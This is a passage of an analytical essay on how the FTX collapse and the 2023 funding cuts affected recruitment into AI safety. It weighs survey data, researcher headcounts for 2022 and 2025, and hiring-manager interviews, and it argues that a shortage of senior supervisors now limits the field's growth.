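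The EA Newsletter was already losing subscribers in December 2022, before cuts to events or student groups could have had much effect, which is some evidence that the scandal caused the decline. The anonymous compiler suggested looking at cancellations and new subscriptions separately, because a rise in cancellations would suggest disillusionment, while a fall in new subscriptions would more likely come from less outreach. But CEA's dashboard showed only the total number of subscribers. About half of all subscribers had also joined during a recruitment push in 2016 and early 2017, so many of the people leaving may have lost interest years earlier.

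Surveys suggest that the FTX scandal mostly affected people who were already involved. In a December 2022 survey of the EA community, 38% of respondents said the crisis had made them less likely to associate with EA. Among 233 university students who had heard of EA, only 13 thought of FTX or its founder when interviewers asked about EA. Student organizers surveyed in May 2023 worried little about FTX's effect on their reputation.

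Newcomers could still have been affected indirectly. In *EA Survey 2022*, respondents most often first heard of EA from someone they knew (22.6%), ahead of 80,000 Hours (13.5%). If over a third of members felt less attached to EA, some of them probably stopped inviting their friends. A program could lose newcomers this way even if its budget hadn't changed and no potential newcomer had heard of FTX.

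A better test of the funding shortage's effect would compare similar programs that did and didn't get funding, such as AI safety courses whose grant applications scored just above and just below the LTFF's bar. The fund has those scores, but nobody has published such a comparison.

### How many people work on AI safety

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (September 2022), the best-known count from before the cuts, put the field at about 300 technical researchers and 100 people in non-technical work such as policy. These figures are full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one. An updated count in September 2025 found about 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers.

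| | 2022 | 2025 | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

Both counts started with a list of organizations and an estimate of how many people at each worked on safety. In 2022, the compiler used staff pages, publications, LinkedIn and conversations with employees, then added about 80 technical researchers who worked independently or elsewhere. He found most of them by checking who had posted on a research forum in the previous six months. For 2025, he used an AI research tool to find organizations and visited their websites to estimate their staff.

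These counts depend heavily on judgment. One reader of the 2022 count thought that 55 or so was a more accurate number of non-technical researchers than the original 93, because several of the listed organizations had few or no staff working on AI safety. The compiler removed two organizations and reduced some other estimates, but he also added people he had missed, and his revised count was near 100. Earlier that year, 80,000 Hours had estimated that 300 people worked on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, with a 90% chance that the true number was between 100 and 1,500.

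The 2025 count has errors in both directions. It lists 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, but a researcher there said about 18 worked on safety. It lists 25 people at a Cambridge research center, where someone thought perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant. Readers also noticed that Chinese groups were missing and that many academics work on safety without belonging to a safety organization. One nonprofit, Apart Research, appears twice.

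Some of the apparent growth also comes from the 2025 list being more complete. The 2022 count covered 20 technical organizations, but the 2025 list includes about 40 that existed by the end of 2022. Those 40 have about 400 staff on the 2025 list, including some at groups that have since closed. If they had been as large in 2022, the technical field would have grown by about half in three years instead of doubling. That estimate is probably too low, because some of them grew. For example, OpenAI's main alignment team had perhaps 5 to 10 people before it became the Superalignment team, with about 20, in 2023.

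These counts can't show whether hiring slowed in 2023. The 2025 estimate seems to give each organization the same number of staff for every year it existed, so its yearly totals change only when an organization opens or closes. A hiring freeze at every existing organization wouldn't change the totals, so the founding dates are more informative.

| Year founded | Technical organizations | Their listed staff | Non-technical organizations | Their listed staff |
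|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14 | 132 | 4 | 41 |
| 2023 | 10 | 136 | 7 | 88 |
| 2024 | 15 | 83 | 11 | 96 |

Fewer technical organizations started in 2023 than in the year before or the year after. This is what you'd expect if new founders couldn't raise money, but a difference of four or five organizations could easily be chance, and the list leaves out most groups that failed. The 2023 cohort also grew large, and includes the UK government's AI Security Institute, with 50 technical staff, and two nonprofits that test AI models for dangerous abilities, METR (31) and Apollo Research (19).

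More recent counts are narrower. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the safety staff at AI companies "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", which would mean a few hundred people at most. The 2025 list has about 110 at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The two estimates are compatible but too rough to show whether the companies hired more safety staff in between.

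The counts are flawed, but they make it very unlikely that the field shrank. In 2022, before FTX collapsed, the compiler fitted a growth curve that implied 484 technical workers by 2025. His new count was 620. Better coverage could explain the difference, so the field may have grown no faster than he expected. But a severe loss of recruits should have left the field well below that curve, unless the other routes into the field made up for the loss.

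### How later entrants found the field

If cuts to conferences and student groups changed how people entered the field, those who entered after 2022 should mention these routes less often. In the 2022 EA Survey, 58% of respondents named 80,000 Hours as important in getting them involved, and 44% named personal contact with people in EA. The 2024 results were similar, but most respondents joined years earlier, so the overall figures would barely change even if recruitment had changed a lot.

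Comparing people by the year they joined is more useful. In the 2024 survey, more recent members were less likely to say that EA Global had helped them have a positive impact or make new connections. They were more likely to name local EA groups as a source of connections, though this rise stopped among the newest members. Both patterns are consistent with fewer conference places and less support for groups.

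However, they would probably appear even without cuts, because someone who joined in 2023 has had only one or two chances to attend an EA Global, far fewer than someone who joined in 2017. Separating the effect of the cuts from the effect of time in the community would require comparing people at the same stage, for example 2023 arrivals surveyed in 2024 with 2021 arrivals surveyed in 2022. The number of respondents also fell by about 40% between the two surveys, so the people who kept responding may differ from those who stopped. The survey covers EA as a whole, so it misses anyone who entered AI safety without becoming part of EA.

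Open Philanthropy's surveys sampled a more relevant population. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, the funder surveyed a few hundred people in 2020 and again in 2023, including staff at AI companies and policy organizations and promising people early in their careers. It asked them to name the four biggest influences on their careers before showing them any list, so they were less likely to credit a program just because they saw its name. Open Philanthropy designed the surveys partly to evaluate its own grants.

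The second survey, in 2023, was too early to show the effect of the cuts. If it picked up influences after two to five years, as the 2020 survey did, it mostly captured those from 2018 to 2021. The high ranking of university groups therefore shows that they mattered before the cuts. A similar survey in 2026 or 2027 would be the first to show much about people who entered the field in 2023.

MATS reports that 80% of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and that 10% founded an organization in the field. This is good evidence that people who got a place could usually find work. The figures are of little use for learning how participants first heard of the field, and they don't cover the applicants MATS rejected.

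### What employers lacked

Employers' complaints can indicate whether they lack applicants or people to supervise new staff. In a 2023 survey of about 25 people working on AI safety, many wanted more experienced colleagues, including senior machine-learning researchers, information security experts and policymakers with technical knowledge. A general shortage of beginners wasn't the main complaint.

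By late 2025, the shortage of senior people was clearer. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that many talented juniors were entering the field but technical organizations had too few people who could supervise them. Even with enough money, a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well.

An organization with four senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors has room for 12 juniors, whether 50 people apply or 500. A grant for more junior salaries doesn't change this, and a larger introductory course only adds applicants. The organization can grow by hiring someone who already works independently, which is why such people are in demand, or by waiting for its juniors to become supervisors.

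The shortage also leads organizations to look for people who need little supervision, and to trust a recommendation from a researcher they know more than a degree, an interview or even a published paper. This helps people who have done a fellowship, because a mentor has watched them work for months. It disadvantages people who taught themselves after failing to get a grant in 2023.

MATS runs a fellowship and raises money for it, so it has an interest in concluding that fellowships are important for hiring. Its finding that juniors already outnumber supervisors is more persuasive, because it could make donors less willing to fund more juniors. The interviews covered few governance organizations, and MATS called its report a synthesis of impressions.

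Other surveys are less complete. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that several leaders recommended the same few programs to people who want to build their skills. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* received 25 responses from people at a meeting of EA leaders, but a shorter version for other organizations received only seven. Such surveys mostly cover well-connected organizations and leave out any group that failed in 2023 because it couldn't pay its first employee.

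By April 2026, organizations were finding it hard to hire operations staff and people to run field-building programs, as well as researchers. Hundreds of people applied for some of these operations and program jobs, but few had both the experience and the knowledge of AI safety that employers wanted. Most fellowships train researchers, so people with general management skills had fewer ways to enter the field.

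The cuts of 2023 can't have caused much of the shortage of senior researchers in 2025. Someone who entered in 2023 would have had about two years' experience by then, and few people can lead a research team that soon. The shortage probably exists mainly because the field was tiny when today's senior researchers joined. There were about 20 full-time technical researchers at the end of 2016 by one estimate, and about 50 in 2020 by another. If recruitment did suffer in 2023, the missing people would matter more towards the end of the decade, when they would have been ready to supervise others.

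AI may reduce the value of extra juniors before then. The people MATS interviewed said senior engineers got much more out of AI coding tools than juniors did, because they could recognize and correct bad designs. Organizations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for routine technical work and more people who can choose good research questions.

### Fewer people, different people, or too few places

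Fewer people entered general EA programs in 2023 than in 2022, but the evidence doesn't support the same claim about AI safety as a whole. AI safety might have grown faster without the cuts. BlueDot's estimate that about 6% of its 2022 students entered the field because of its course allows a rough estimate of the loss. CEA's online introductory course was on track to enroll 247 fewer people in 2023. If those people would have entered AI safety at the same rate, the field lost about 14 people.

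The real loss from that course was probably smaller, because it covers every EA cause, while BlueDot's students had already chosen AI. Cuts to conferences, retreats and student groups would add to the total, and some of the people lost might have been exceptional. But published counts show that the field gained roughly 700 workers between 2022 and 2025, and even if the loss were several times larger, it would be hard to see in those counts.

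The evidence that different people entered the field is stronger than the evidence that fewer did. In 2022, about 45 researchers on Google Scholar listed AI governance as an interest, and by 2025 more than 300 did. Some of them may have added a fashionable label to work they were already doing. Government staffing is stronger evidence of a change. The British and American AI safety institutes and the EU's AI Office, none of which existed in 2022, had about 135 people on the 2025 lists, or 12% of the field. Governments pay these people, and a civil servant or experienced engineer can get such a job without attending an EA conference. But nobody has published how many of them came through EA, and some trained in programs that EA donors funded.

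The evidence is strongest for the third claim, that people came to the field but then found no funded place. In 2023, applications to the LTFF rose while its grants fell, and its managers thought they were turning down people worth supporting.

Jobs remained scarce after funding recovered. According to an April 2026 estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish AI safety research fellowships that year, about twice as many as worked in the whole field by the 2025 count. If the field kept growing by 40% a year, it would add about 440 jobs in 2026, or roughly one for every five fellows. A fellow's actual chance of finding a job is better than that, because some fellows already have jobs or return to a PhD, some do more than one fellowship, and the count misses many academics. It is probably still lower than the 80% that MATS reports for its earlier participants, since MATS is among the most selective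 programs.

Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of their applicants, yet several have admitted fewer people than they had room for. In 2023, an applicant could miss out because a fund had run short of money. By 2026, the usual obstacles were too few supervisors and too few staff to review thousands of applications carefully.
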